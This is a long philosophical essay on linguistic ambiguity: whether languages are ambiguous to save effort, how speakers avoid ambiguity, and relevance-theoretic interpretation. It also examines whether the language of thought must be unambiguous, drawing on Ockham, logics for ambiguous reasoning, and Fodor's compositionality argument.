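Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how anyone could test the proof itself, but if the argument from effort is right, easier words should have more meanings. They checked this with a database of 65,417 English word forms, 310,668 German ones and 277,522 Dutch ones. For each form they counted the different words that share its pronunciation, as "we" and "wee" do. In all three languages, shorter forms and more frequent forms had more meanings, and each effect held when they controlled for the other. Forms with more typical sound sequences also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but in English the main analysis showed a weak trend in the opposite direction.

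They then counted the related senses of more than 25,000 English nouns, verbs and adjectives. "Run", for example, has related senses in "John runs to the store" and "the train runs between Boston and New York". The predicted pattern appeared in all three word classes. A third test, on syllables, gave less support because longer German syllables appeared in more words instead of fewer.

A word with more meanings will come up more often for that reason alone, which makes frequency a tricky measure here. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that the number of meanings would then rise in proportion to frequency, which is not the relationship they found. They ask what theory, other than one based on efficient communication, could predict that easy words would be more ambiguous.

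*Miller's monkey updated*, by Caplan, Kodner and Yang, shows that a partly random process can produce vocabularies with much the same statistics as those of English, German and Dutch. The psychologist George Miller had pointed out that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, with an occasional space, would produce short "words" most often. Caplan and colleagues built a more sophisticated monkey, a program that strings sounds together according to the patterns of a real language and assigns meanings at random. No one in the model speaks, listens or saves effort. For English words recorded since 1900, a variant with a more realistic treatment of meaning scored better on the measures of efficiency than English did. The natural explanation is that a random process produces short, typical-sounding forms again and again, so they collect more meanings.

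Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, a defence of Chomsky, points out a confound. "Judge" can be a noun or a verb, which counts as an ambiguity in the database, while "evaluate" can only be a verb and "evaluation" only a noun. The endings that make these words longer also rule out the other reading. Svenonius adds that avoiding an ambiguity need not take any effort. When English borrowed the French *banque*, speakers could have called the new institution a "bonk" or a "pank", which are as short as "bank" and were not already used for the side of a river.

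Inference may not be so easy either. In *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, Trott and Bergen (2022) estimated how many meanings each word form would have if meanings were assigned without favouring speakers or hearers, in proportion to how typical the form's sounds were among words of the same length. The sound shared by "steak" and "stake" has three entries in their English data, but this baseline predicts about seven. In all six languages they studied (English, Dutch, German, French, Japanese and Mandarin), frequent forms had more meanings than rare ones, but fewer than the baseline predicted. This is what we would expect if ambiguity takes hearers effort and languages tend to lose it where hearers would meet it most often.

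The word counts therefore do not establish that languages became ambiguous to save effort, and the best comparison suggests some pressure against ambiguity. But the economy argument does not depend on these counts, because most of what speakers leave out, such as who owns the car or where it is raining, does not appear in any count of dictionary meanings. These omissions do save syllables, and the hearer often already knows the missing information.

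### How often speakers avoid ambiguity

If hearers usually work out what speakers mean, speakers should not need to take much care to avoid ambiguity. Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005) tested this in *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?* by asking people to describe a picture of a bat, the flying mammal, when another picture meant that the word "bat" was not enough to identify it. The other picture was sometimes of a baseball bat and sometimes of a larger flying bat. The word "bat" has the same meaning for both flying animals but still doesn't identify which one the speaker means.

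Speakers almost always avoided ambiguity between two bats of the same kind, for example by saying "small bat". They only sometimes avoided ambiguity between the animal and the baseball bat, and they did so no more often when they knew they would have to describe the baseball bat next. But once they had called the animal a "bat", they consistently avoided using the word again for the baseball bat.

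These results bear on whether people think in words. If the speakers had been thinking of the two objects with the English word "bat", one might expect them to notice the clash before they spoke. Instead, they seem to have kept the animal and the baseball bat apart in thought and noticed the shared name after saying it, as if the name came to mind late. Someone who holds that people think in English could reply that English has two words that happen to sound alike, and that the speakers were thinking in those words without attending to the sounds. That reply is reasonable for "bat", but it means that the words of thought are no longer just the sounds people hear in their heads.

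People take more trouble to avoid ambiguity in conversation. In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, Haywood, Pickering and Branigan (2005) had pairs of people take turns giving and following instructions to move objects around a grid. The speakers tended to copy the grammatical form their partner had just used, which is easy, but they also sometimes disambiguated their instructions.

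Ferrell and Rohde, in *Seeing the moose with binoculars*, found that speakers avoided ambiguity much more often. Their 80 participants heard a one-minute story containing sentences such as "Zainab saw a moose with binoculars", saw a cartoon that settled the meaning (in this case, the moose had the binoculars), and retold the story to someone who had not seen the cartoon. Without being told to be clear, they avoided the ambiguity 73.9% of the time overall. The rate was 80.3% for pronouns, 78.8% for groupings like the one about the binoculars, and 61.7% for scope, which did not differ reliably from an even split. The reported figures for ambiguous words conflict, since the percentage is 70.6% but the odds are 0.62, which would correspond to about 38%.

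An even split is also a doubtful baseline, because people rarely retell a story word for word, and some of their new wordings would be unambiguous by accident. A comparison group retelling sentences to a listener who had seen the cartoon would show how much of the 73.9% was deliberate.

### Chomsky's opposite conclusion

Noam Chomsky has long treated ambiguity as evidence that language is not designed for communication. In an interview published in 2002, he said that the use of language for communication "might turn out to be a kind of ...", or by-product. He argued that ambiguity would be a poor feature for language to have if its purpose were to prevent misunderstanding.

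Svenonius, who defends this view, focuses on structural ambiguities. "What did John say that Mary believed?" can ask what Mary believed, according to John, or which of John's remarks Mary believed. The reading depends on where the listener mentally puts "what" back into the sentence, since speakers leave that place silent. "Everybody didn't like the movie" can mean that everybody disliked it or that not everybody liked it. According to Svenonius, such ambiguities bring little gain in efficiency. That is true of the movie sentence, since "Not everybody liked the movie" is a syllable shorter. It is not quite true of the question, where pronouncing an extra "it" in the silent place would add a syllable. So the economy argument explains silent places and reused words much better than it explains scope ambiguities like the one in the movie sentence. Scope is also one of the cases that best support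 the claim that an inner code must have structure that public sentences don't show.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, reject Chomsky's inference. Their main evidence comes from people who lose language through brain damage but can still reason. They repeat that ambiguity is useful to speakers, and add that a language without it would need a much bigger vocabulary and grammar. They cite an artificial language designed to avoid ambiguity, which proved too complicated to learn and so has been revised several times.

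They also turn Chomsky's argument around. If language were primarily for thinking, they write, ambiguity would be unexpected, "given that our thoughts do not seem ambiguous". This is the argument from ambiguity again, with no support for the premise about thoughts. Svenonius accepts that premise. On his account, the ambiguity of the sentence about the movie never occurs to the person having the thought, and arises only when that person puts the thought into pronounceable form. He and Chomsky use "language" to mean the capacity that builds the structures, so an objection based on ambiguous strings does not apply to their view, though it does count against the view that people think in the strings themselves.

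### From the sentence to the thought

In *Relevance* (1986), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson call the oldest picture of communication the code model. On this model, a speaker uses a code to turn a thought into a signal, and a hearer with the same code turns the signal back into the thought. Morse code works like this. If English did too, knowing English would be enough to understand anything said in it, as long as the words were heard clearly.

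A supporter of the model could add rules to the code that refer to the context, like the one for "I", but "John's car" has no such rule. Even if it had one, speaker and hearer would have to apply it to the same facts, and each would have to know which facts the other was using. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* illustrates the difficulty with a request to pass "that one", made with only a vague gesture. The person asking must guess which object the listener will pick, the listener must guess which one the other person expects, and reasoning about each other's thoughts never settles the question. Saying more doesn't necessarily help, because the extra words need interpreting too. The paper proposes that both people ask which interpretation they would agree on if they could discuss it, given what they both know and want.

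The main alternative to the code model comes from Grice. In his 1957 paper "Meaning", he proposed that a speaker who means something intends to affect a hearer, and intends the hearer to recognise that intention. On this inferential model, the speaker provides evidence of an intention, and the hearer infers the intention from that evidence. Words are one kind of evidence. A person who is asked how the holiday was and silently holds up a bandaged foot has communicated something without using a code.

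Sperber and Wilson combine the two models. Hearers do decode sentences, but what they get by decoding is only a piece of evidence, and inference does the rest. Suppose that Ann and Ben are about to take their daughter Kate to a cricket match. Ben asks, "Are we ready?" and Ann says, "The bat's too small." To understand her, Ben has to do the following:

1. From his knowledge of English, he gets an incomplete pattern: a certain bat, of one of two kinds, is too small for something or somebody.
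2. He takes "bat" in the sense of a club, because they are packing for cricket.
3. He takes "the bat" to refer to the one he has just put in the bag, and not the one in the school cupboard.
4. He fills in "too small" with "for Kate to play with today".
5. He concludes that they are not ready and will have to borrow another bat, which answers his question although no word of Ann's reply means "no".

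Ben need not take these steps in this order. Because he asked a question and expects an answer, he may already be favouring clubs over mammals while Ann is still speaking. According to Sperber and Wilson, hearers try interpretations in the order in which they come to mind, and stop at the first one that is as relevant as they had a right to expect, meaning that it tells them enough to be worth the effort. Ben therefore doesn't have to consider every possible interpretation, which would take too long.

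This account explains why speakers are so often ambiguous, which puzzled followers of Grice. His rules of conversation included "Avoid ambiguity", and he thought that a speaker who openly breaks a rule does so to suggest something further. But Wasow observes in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated* that speakers routinely break this rule for no apparent purpose. If hearers normally stop at the first satisfactory interpretation, a speaker who can predict which one it will be has no reason to mention the others, and may well never have thought of them.

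The inferential model does not by itself prove that there is a separate inner code. On this model, Ben must represent a conclusion that contains more than Ann's words do, but someone who holds that we think in English could say that he represents it with a longer English sentence, such as "The cricket bat in the bag is too small for Kate to play with today." That sentence also leaves things out, so they would have to explain why Ben needs to interpret Ann's words but not his own.

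### More concepts than words

Step 4 of Ben's reasoning changed what "too small" contributed to his conclusion. Sperber and Wilson think this happens to most words most of the time. In "The Mapping between the Mental and the Public Lexicon" (1998), they argue that there are far more concepts in the mental lexicon than words in the public lexicon. The public lexicon consists of the words that a community shares. The mental lexicon consists of the concepts that one person can use as elements of thoughts, and Sperber and Wilson take these concepts to be words of mentalese.

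Hearers have to fill in the meaning of even ordinary verbs and adjectives. Opening a bottle, opening a book and opening a washing machine are different actions, and even the last varies, since someone with dirty laundry opens the door and a repairer might take off the back. When a woman invited to the cinema answers "I'm tired", she means that she is too tired to go, not merely that she is tired to some degree, as most people are by evening. Sperber and Wilson hold that the hearer starts from the word "tired" and arrives at a narrower concept that fits the occasion and for which English has no word. They suggest that words in general may work somewhat like "my" or "near", which plainly need filling in from the context.

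The other reason is that it is easier to add a concept to the mental lexicon than a word to the public one. A new word is of little use until other people understand it, and a whole community is slow to coordinate on one, whereas one person can form and use a new concept alone. A mechanic can learn to recognise a particular rattle and think about it for years without naming it. Two mechanics who work together can even communicate about it by saying "that noise again".

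If there are many more concepts than words, one word cannot always stand for one concept, and thinking only in public words would lose distinctions that people evidently make. But the number of concepts depends on how one counts. A person may have a single general concept of opening and rely on knowledge about bottles, books and washing machines to know what to expect in each case. The word "open" would then match one concept, and the variety would lie in the person's other beliefs. The examples alone do not decide between these descriptions. The unnamed rattle is better evidence, because the mechanic has a concept that no single word expresses, though someone who holds that people think in English could still describe it as "that noise" together with a memory of the sound.

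### When there is no single thought to recover

So far the hearer's job has been to recover the thought that the speaker had. The philosopher Ray Buchanan, in "A Puzzle about Meaning and Communication" (2010), describes a case in which there may be no such thought. A man who is getting ready for a party tells a friend, "Every beer is in the bucket." He doesn't mean every beer in the world. He could mean any of these:

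- Every beer at the party is in the bucket.
- Every beer that the two of them bought is in the bucket.
- Every beer that they are going to serve is in the bucket.

These are different propositions. If a guest arrives with a bottle in her hand, the first becomes false and the second may still be true. The host has probably never considered the difference, and his intentions don't favour any one proposition over the others. If he meant exactly one, a friend who thought of another would have misunderstood him, but the friend seems to understand him well. If he meant all of them, the friend would have to think of all of them to understand him fully, and no one does that. Yet he certainly meant something, and the friend knows what to do when a guest asks for a beer.

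Buchanan concludes that speakers in such cases mean something like a type of proposition, rather than a proposition. The type is a pattern that each of the candidates fits, and it is not itself true or false. The friend understands the speaker by thinking of a proposition of that type.

This case is stranger than the omissions that the economy argument explains. A speaker who says "It is raining" leaves out a place that both parties know. The host never had a particular restriction on "every beer" in mind, so he did not leave one out. The entropy calculation does not apply directly either, because it assumes that the speaker intends one of a set of separate meanings.

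Someone who believes that thought is explicit could answer that the host did have a single definite thought, but that none of the English descriptions captures it. He may have had those particular bottles in mind, having carried them in from the car. But then his friend, who did not carry the bottles and may never have seen them, would have understood him by thinking something else. The code model, on which the hearer ends up with the speaker's own thought, would therefore be wrong even when communication goes smoothly.

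The philosopher Jeffrey King has argued that such cases are common. His book *Felicitous Underspecification* (2021) is about context-dependent expressions that speakers use properly even when the context does not give them a unique value. King had earlier proposed that an expression like "that" gets its value from the speaker's intention, provided that an attentive and reasonable hearer could recognise the intention. If the speaker has no definite intention, the expression has a range of candidate values and nothing determines which is correct. For example, someone on a hill might wave a hand at the town below and say to a friend, "That would be a good place to live." The gesture doesn't mark the town's boundaries, and the speaker hasn't thought about where they are. The two can talk for an hour about living there without deciding whether the farms across the river count, a question that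 will matter only if one of them starts looking at a farmhouse.

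## Reasons for holding that thoughts are not ambiguous

The two friends on the hill talked happily about the town without ever settling where it ended. Cases like theirs make it harder to believe the first premise of the argument from ambiguity, that whatever people think in must be explicit. Defenders of the premise appeal to what thinkers know about their own thoughts, what a mechanism needs to reason reliably, the fact that interpretation has to end somewhere, and the way thoughts lead to actions. Some of these reasons concern ambiguity in the narrow sense and others concern incompleteness, and an inner code could have one fault without the other.

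### Knowing which one you mean

Pinker argues for the premise by saying that the headline writer knew which sense of "case" was right. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique make the same point about thoughts in general, claiming that people know their thoughts are complete and do not have to interpret them to find out what information they contain. The two philosophers call this less an argument than a "phenomenological realization", which anyone can confirm by paying attention to their own thinking.

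However, people also know what they mean when they use ambiguous words. A woman who tells a friend "I'm going to the bank" knows that she means the one with the cash machines, although the English sentence is ambiguous. A defender of mentalese will say that she knows this because the thought behind her words is unambiguous, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Someone who holds that she thinks in English can say instead that, on this occasion, the word "bank" in her mind is connected with her memory of the building, her wish for cash and her readiness to infer that she will need her card, and with nothing to do with rivers. These connections might be enough to settle what she means.

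Her certainty is not evidence for one explanation over the other, because she would have it in both cases. If she thinks in English and asks herself what she was thinking about, she will answer "the bank", and the word will again have its financial sense, because the same connections that settled the meaning of her thought also settle the meaning of her answer. She could be just as certain if she were mistaken, for instance if she had been using one inner name for two people without noticing, as in some cases that the philosopher Paul Boghossian discusses. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique set aside problems that arise from externalism, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

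The thinker's knowledge therefore shows only that something settles the meaning. Whether the inner symbol itself could still be ambiguous depends on what makes two tokens in the head tokens of the same symbol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular answer is that they must play the same role in the person's mental processes. Susan Schneider defends a strict version that counts every detail of the role. On this version, an inner "bank" that leads to thoughts about cash and an inner "bank" that leads to thoughts about ducks are different symbols, however alike they are in other ways. This makes the premise easy to defend, but it also helps those who believe we think in English, since the inner English words would be unambiguous too. The argument would still count against the idea that people think in mere strings of sounds.

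### Ockham's equivocal concepts

Another possible answer is that a word of mentalese has its meaning by nature, so a word with a different meaning would have to be a different word. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this view to William of Ockham, who also gave an early version of the claim that only public words are ambiguous.

Ockham, in Chapter 13 of Book I of the *Summa Logicae*, calls a spoken word equivocal if it is subordinate to several concepts. "Dog" can signify a kind of animal or a constellation. "Man" first signified human beings, and people later extended it to statues and pictures that resemble them. Words have their meanings by convention, so people can give one word as many meanings as they like. But Ockham held that a concept signifies things naturally, by resembling them. He concluded that a concept, properly speaking, is neither equivocal nor univocal.

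Spade (1980), in *Synonymy and Equivocation in Ockham's Mental Language*, suggests a further reason for holding that concepts are not ambiguous. If a concept were a natural likeness of both dogs and the constellation called the Dog, it would simply be a broader concept that covered both. It would be like the phrase "instrument for writing or enclosure for animals", which has one meaning that covers two kinds of thing, rather than the ambiguous English word "pen". This reasoning depends on the idea that concepts resemble what they signify, and Spade admits that this resemblance is notoriously difficult to explain.

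Ockham also described another kind of equivocation, which does not require a word to have two meanings. It depends on what medieval logicians called supposition, which is what a term stands for in a particular sentence. Ockham, in Chapter 64 of Book I, distinguishes three kinds:

| Supposition | What the term stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The things it signifies | Every man is an animal |
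| Simple | The concept | Man is a species |
| Material | The word | Man is a noun |

Using a term for things in one premise and for concepts in another leads to fallacies. Ockham discusses an example in Chapter 4 of Book III-4: man and animal are the same thing; man is a species and animal is a genus; therefore a genus and a species are the same thing. The first premise is about men and the second is about concepts. Ockham adds that this kind of equivocation can occur "in a purely mental proposition". If he is right, the mental sentence *man is a species* can be about men, which makes it false, or about the concept of man, which makes it true, so the language of thought contains ambiguous sentences.

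Spade thinks that Ockham should not have allowed this. The truth of a mental sentence would then depend not only on its parts, their arrangement and the way the world is, but also on whatever determined what its terms stood for on each occasion. Spade can suggest only that the thinker has acquired two dispositions and exercises one of them, much as a speaker exercises one of several habits in using the word "dog". But he is not sure that this makes sense for concepts. If such dispositions were not innate, mental language would be partly conventional, and someone could perversely acquire a disposition to make the concept of man stand only for donkeys.

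Spade's more serious objection is that if concepts could stand for themselves in mental sentences, people would not always know what they were asserting. The concept *man* is a thought of men, so someone could use it to assert something about a concept while thinking only of men. The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan avoided this problem by holding that mental terms always stand for what they signify. On his view, the true reading of the spoken sentence "Man is a species" corresponds to a mental sentence that refers to the concept *man* by means of a separate concept.

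Buridan also removed an ambiguity that Ockham saw in sentences about the past and the future. For Ockham, "Some boy was old" can mean either that someone who is now a boy was old, or that someone who was once a boy was old. Buridan took the subject of such a sentence to cover both groups, so the example means that someone who is or was a boy was old. The sentence is then general, like the word "aunt", rather than ambiguous.

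Panaccio and Pelletier (2025) defend Ockham in *The Threat of Pernicious Ambiguity*, arguing that a thinker can change what a mental term stands for only by a conscious, reflexive act. They think this rules out the ambiguity in *man is a species* except in extreme cases. They consider the ambiguity of tense a more realistic possibility but think it is usually absent or harmless. Their argument about conscious acts answers much of Spade's worry, because someone who had consciously decided to think about the concept of man would know what the sentence was about. But they also concede that an act of the thinker, and not the mental sentence alone, can fix the meaning. Defended in this way, Ockham's theory is an example of a language of thought in which thinkers know what they mean although a few mental sentences are ambiguous.

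### A reasoner that responds only to shapes

Mechanical reasoning gives a stronger reason for wanting one symbol for each meaning. Fodor often remarked that Alan Turing had made it possible to explain how a physical device could reason. A Turing machine responds only to the shapes and arrangement of symbols, but it can have rules that never lead from true sentences to a false one. Pinker, following McDermott, thinks the human mind works like a Turing machine. As Vicente and Martínez-Manrique explain the argument, such a machine could not think in English because it would need a distinct term for each concept.

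Imagine that the device has stored two sentences, one after learning about rivers and the other after learning about companies:

1. Every bank is land beside water.
2. Barclays is a bank.

In logical notation, with *b* for Barclays, these are ∀*x* (Bank(*x*) → Land(*x*)) and Bank(*b*). One of the device's rules allows it to remove "∀*x*" and replace *x* with any name, so it writes:

Bank(*b*) → Land(*b*)

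Under another rule, when the device has a formula with an arrow and a formula of the same shape as the part to the left of the arrow, it writes the part to the right. Bank(*b*) has the required shape, so the device writes Land(*b*), which means that Barclays is land beside water. This conclusion is false, even though the device followed its rules correctly and both stored sentences were true in the senses in which it acquired them.

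The possible combinations of readings show what went wrong:

| "Bank" in sentence 1 | "Bank" in sentence 2 | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | Riverside | True | False | False |
| Company | Company | False | True | False |
| Riverside | Company | True | True | False |
| Company | Riverside | False | False | False |

When "bank" has the same sense in both sentences, the inference is valid but starts from a false premise. The device draws a false conclusion from true premises only in the third row, where the senses differ. If the device had two symbols, Bank₁ for riversides and Bank₂ for companies, their shapes would not match and it would not draw the conclusion.

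The device cannot detect the mistake from the shapes alone. Vanackere observes in *Minimizing Ambiguity and Paraconsistency* that formal logic can detect an ambiguity only if an inconsistency appears, which would happen here if the device had also stored that Barclays is not land.

Having two symbols for "bank" does not solve the whole problem. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique give an example that has no word like that. From "All students went on strike" and "All strikers try to destabilize the Government", the machine will infer that all students try to destabilize the Government and, if it knows that Peter is a student, that Peter does too. But the first sentence may have been about the students at one university, and Peter may go to a school that has never had a strike. "Students" means the same thing throughout, and the error comes from leaving out which students the speaker meant. McDermott's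 example of an elephant and its tusks, which Pinker uses, raises a further question about what the machine's formulas have to distinguish.

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique point out that this argument will not convince anyone who denies that the mind works like a Turing machine. But someone who accepts the comparison can also object, because a machine could have rules designed for ambiguous symbols.

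### Rules for ambiguous formulas

The most cautious rule would treat every occurrence of a word as a new symbol. Vanackere notes that all of classical logic would then be safe to use but would no longer yield many of the usual conclusions. Given "Every bank lends money" and "Barclays is a bank", the device could not conclude that Barclays lends money, because "bank" would be a different symbol in each sentence.

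David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* considers sentences that are both true and false, as an ambiguous sentence is if one of its readings is true and the other false. Suppose Ann is sitting by the river, far from any branch of Barclays. "Ann is at the bank or she is at home" is true on the riverside reading, and "Ann is not at the bank" is true on the other. Classical logic lets us infer from these that Ann is at home, which is false. A logic that is safe for equivocators therefore has to give up this pattern of inference, known as disjunctive syllogism, along with the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. Giving up disjunctive syllogism is a serious loss, because people use it whenever they conclude that the keys must be in the coat because they are not in the drawer.

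Reyle, in *On Reasoning with Ambiguities*, keeps much more. "Everybody didn't sleep" can mean that nobody slept or that not everybody did. Reyle represents it with separate pieces for "everybody", "not" and "sleep", and specifies that both "everybody" and "not" govern "sleep", but leaves open which of them governs the other. A formula that leaves something open in this way is underspecified. Reyle then considers when a conclusion follows from ambiguous premises, and finds that the simple definitions fail:

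- If at least one reading of the conclusion must follow from each reading of the premises, then "Everybody slept or everybody didn't sleep" is a logical truth. But it seems false if half of them slept.
- If every reading of the conclusion must follow from each reading of the premises, an ambiguous sentence does not even follow from itself.
- If it is enough for one reading of the conclusion to follow from one reading of the premises, then "There is a big building in front of my house" follows from "There is a big plant in front of my house".

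Reyle's solution is to put an index on ambiguous sentences, and to require sentences with the same index to have the same reading. Let δ be any choice of readings that obeys this requirement, Γ the premises, γ the conclusion, and ⊨ the relation of logically implying. Then γ follows from Γ if and only if:

δ(Γ) ⊨ δ(γ) for every δ.

These examples show which inferences are correct:

| Premises | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? |
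|---|---|---|
| If the students get £10, they buy books. The students get £10. | They buy books. | Yes, if "get £10" means "each" both times or "between them" both times |
| Everybody didn't sleep. Anyone who snores is asleep. | Everybody didn't snore. | Yes, on either reading |
| At least one problem preoccupies every politician. John is a politician. | At least one problem preoccupies John. | Yes, on either reading |
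| Everybody didn't come. | Every woman didn't come. | No, because perhaps only one man stayed away |
| Three boys got £10. | Three boys got £10 each. | No, because they may have shared it |

Reyle's rules derive the correct conclusions without first listing the readings. For example, "sleep" comes under exactly one negation on both readings of "Everybody didn't sleep", and a word in that position can safely be replaced with a more specific one. Since everyone who snores is asleep, the device can replace "sleep" with "snore" without determining whether "everybody" governs "not".

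Some ordinary methods of proof don't work when the conclusion is ambiguous in this way. To prove "Everybody didn't snore", a logician might pick an arbitrary person and show that this person didn't snore. But this method gives "everybody" wider scope, so it proves only the reading on which nobody snored. Assuming that everybody snored and deriving a contradiction gives "not" wider scope instead. Reyle concludes that neither method is available unless the formula already specifies which operator has wider scope.

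Reyle notes that van Deemter addressed reasoning with ambiguities in 1991. Van Eijck and Jaspars (1997), in *The Logic of Ambiguity*, propose a logic in which conclusions still hold after further disambiguation. In *Co-Indexing Labelled DRSs to Represent and Reason with Ambiguities*, which extends the approach to plurals, Reyle argues that a reasoner can also detect an inconsistency without choosing a reading.

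These logics show that a mechanical reasoner can use ambiguous formulas, which is enough to refute the simplest version of the argument. But they do not by themselves make the "bank" inference safe. If the device applies Reyle's treatment to the two sentences about banks and "bank" has the same index in both, it will still conclude that Barclays is land. If the indices differ, Reyle's rule blocks the inference unless the device can show that the two uses are equivalent. The device must therefore record that it acquired the two sentences in different senses, even if it does not record what the senses are. English spelling does not record this. Reyle also mentions a bolder strategy, in which the reasoner accepts the conclusion provisionally and may later give it up, but this requires keeping track of whole proofs.

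The mechanical argument supports a narrower claim than the premise, namely that an inner code must mark which uses of a symbol belong together. Using two symbols for "bank" would be the simplest way to do this, but an English word with an index would also work.

### Where interpretation ends

Someone who holds that Ben thinks in English still has to explain why he must interpret Ann's "The bat's too small" but not his own conclusion. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique offer a general argument that he would have to interpret the conclusion too if it were inexplicit. To interpret an inexplicit sentence, a person has to combine the information in it with information from the context. If the language they do this in is also inexplicit, the result needs interpreting in turn, and so on. Since interpretation does end, it must end in an explicit language. Interpretation takes place in thought, so the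 ultimate language of thought is explicit.

The argument assumes that an inexplicit inner sentence is of no use until something interprets it. In many programming languages, "+" adds numbers but joins pieces of text, so 2 + 3 gives 5 while "2" + "3", where the quotation marks show that the digits are text, gives "23". The computer can choose between these operations by checking a label attached to each piece of data, without formulating a sentence about what "+" means on that occasion. Perhaps an inner "bank" works in the same way, and the thinker's other mental states determine which inferences and actions it leads to. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's formulation is compatible with this, because it concerns someone who must do the interpreting "by linguistic means".

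Defenders of mentalese give a similar reply to a different objection. Simon Blackburn argued that if understanding a word means representing what it stands for, then understanding a word of mentalese would require another language, and so on forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the standard response is that people do not understand mentalese in that sense. They think in its symbols without perceiving or interpreting them, and their thinking fits what the symbols mean. If this is a good answer, someone who believes that Ben thinks in English can give it too. Ben interprets Ann's English because he hears it, but he thinks in his own English and so does not interpret it.

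A defender of mentalese can reply that a symbol with one meaning needs only one routine, which the mind can apply every time, while a symbol with two meanings needs two routines and something to select the right one. This is correct, and the computer is an example, since it could not use "+" properly without the labels. But a label is not an interpretation, and the selection may depend on a difference elsewhere in the mind, outside any sentence.

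Massimo Poesio's *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* describes a real case of this kind. Most programs that process language use representations that leave matters such as scope open and have no meaning beyond what the program's procedures give them. These procedures normally go on to build the separate readings, so the open representations are a step toward more explicit ones. This is what one would expect from the regress argument, although the argument does not rule out other arrangements.

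### What John's sister has to think

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's objection to minimalism also supports the first premise. Someone who thought only that John was ready, without thinking whether he was ready for his lecture or for fatherhood, would not know how to act on that thought.

No thought leads to an action by itself, though. Even the thought that John is ready for his lecture will not make anyone unlock the hall unless they want the lecture to start. If other mental states contribute to every action, they might also supply what a thought leaves out. A caretaker who deals with John only when John needs the hall could manage with an inner sentence that meant no more than "John is ready". Similarly, Perry's Z-landers could take their umbrellas at the right times without thinking about where it is raining, because the only rain that concerns them is the rain where they are.

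This arrangement works only if the missing part stays the same. On a single afternoon, John's sister may think that he is ready for the lecture but not for the baby, and make plans based on both thoughts. If her inner sentences were only "John is ready" and "John is not ready", a reasoner that responded to their shapes would treat them as a contradiction. Something in her mind has to distinguish the two kinds of readiness.

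This could be an extra part of the inner sentence, as the defender of mentalese supposes, or a link between the bare sentence and her other beliefs about the lecture or the baby. A link would have to accompany the sentence in every inference and plan in which she used it, so it would be hard to say how it differed from an extra part. Even if the two did differ, Schneider's way of counting symbols, which considers every detail of their role, would give her two symbols for readiness.

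The argument from action requires only that a person's mental states differ whenever the difference affects what the person does. It does not require every thought to express exactly one proposition. The friend who heard that every beer was in the bucket could fetch a beer for a guest without deciding whether "every beer" included the bottle in the guest's hand.

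## Fodor's argument that thought has its content first

Fodor had a further reason to separate thought from public language, which concerns where each gets its content. In "Language, Thought and Compositionality" (2001), he asks whether sentences get their meaning from the thoughts they express, or whether thoughts get their content from the words and sentences people use. He answers that thought has its content first, and that compositionality is enough to decide the question. In *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?* (2019), Krempel sets out Fodor's argument in detail and concludes that it is circular.

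### Content in the first instance

A red traffic light means "stop" because people agreed to treat it that way. Its content is derived, because explaining it requires mentioning what people think. A representation has its content "in the first instance", or underived, if that content can be explained without mentioning the content of another representation. According to Werning's *How to Compose Contents* (2002), Fodor sometimes suggests that an inner symbol, DOG, represents dogs because a causal law connects it with dogs. Dogs are not representations, so this explanation does not rely on the content of another representation. The English word "dog" would then have derived content, because it would mean dogs only because people use it to express thoughts that contain DOG.

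"First" refers to the order of explanation, not time. A child may hear the word "platypus" before thinking about a platypus, but Fodor can still hold that the word gets its meaning from the thoughts of the adults who use it.

His argument has three premises:

1. Either sentences get their content from thoughts, or thoughts get theirs from sentences.
2. Whichever of them has underived content is compositional.
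3. Public languages are not compositional.

So sentences get their content from thoughts.

Fodor assumes there is no third option. One might object that language and thought each borrow content from the other, since most people can think about quarks only because they have heard physicists' word for them. But Fodor is asking about language and thought as whole systems, so a few borrowed concepts would not change the answer much.

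Fodor thinks underived content must be compositional because of his older argument for the language of thought, which appeals to productivity, the ability to have indefinitely many new thoughts, and systematicity, the ability to think that Abdel called Louise if one can think that Louise called Abdel. Thoughts made of parts that people can recombine would explain both abilities. Without such parts, a thinker would be like a tourist who has memorised the phrase-book sentence for "My wife is looking for my brother" but doesn't know how to say "My brother is looking for my wife." The thinker would also need to store a separate representation for each of an unlimited number of thoughts.

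A system that gets its content from another system could, in principle, lack compositionality. If each English sentence took its whole content from a thought, English would not need to build sentence meanings from the meanings of their parts. Fodor therefore expects compositionality to show whether language or thought has its content first.

Fodor supports the premise that public languages are not compositional with examples such as "It is three o'clock". If someone says this in the middle of the afternoon, the thought, according to Fodor, is that it is three o'clock in the afternoon, here and now. But no word in the sentence stands for the afternoon, and someone could also say the same sentence at three in the morning. So either the sentence and the thought have different contents, or the sentence has a content that its parts do not supply. Fodor finds it "preposterous" that the contents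 should differ, and concludes that the sentence is not compositional.

Fodor is using a demanding standard. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique report that Reinaldo Elugardo reads him as requiring every part of a sentence to correspond to a part of its content, and vice versa. "It is three o'clock" seems to fail both requirements, because "it" stands for nothing and no part of the sentence stands for the afternoon. Elugardo denies that compositionality requires such a match.

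### What the parts have to determine

Fodor told Jönsson and Brinck (2005), in *Compositionality and other issues in the philosophy of mind and language*, that he knew of no useful working definition of compositionality. The usual formula, that the meaning of a whole is a function of its parts' meanings and their arrangement, is very easy to satisfy. A function only has to give the same output for the same inputs. If no two expressions in a language mean exactly the same thing, no two sentences give the function the same inputs, so a suitable function exists however strange the sentences' meanings are. Krempel quotes Zoltán Szabó's comparison: there is probably a function from each country's GDP to the number of its bald citizens, but GDP does not determine how many people are bald.

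The logician Wilfrid Hodges proved a general result of this kind. The editors Werning, Machery and Schurz (2005) explain in *The Compositionality of Meaning and Content* that one can give a compositional semantics to any language whose syntax is specified, but that this is not always possible once the meanings of its simplest expressions are constrained. Hodges's result therefore does not settle whether English, whose words already have meanings, is compositional in an interesting sense.

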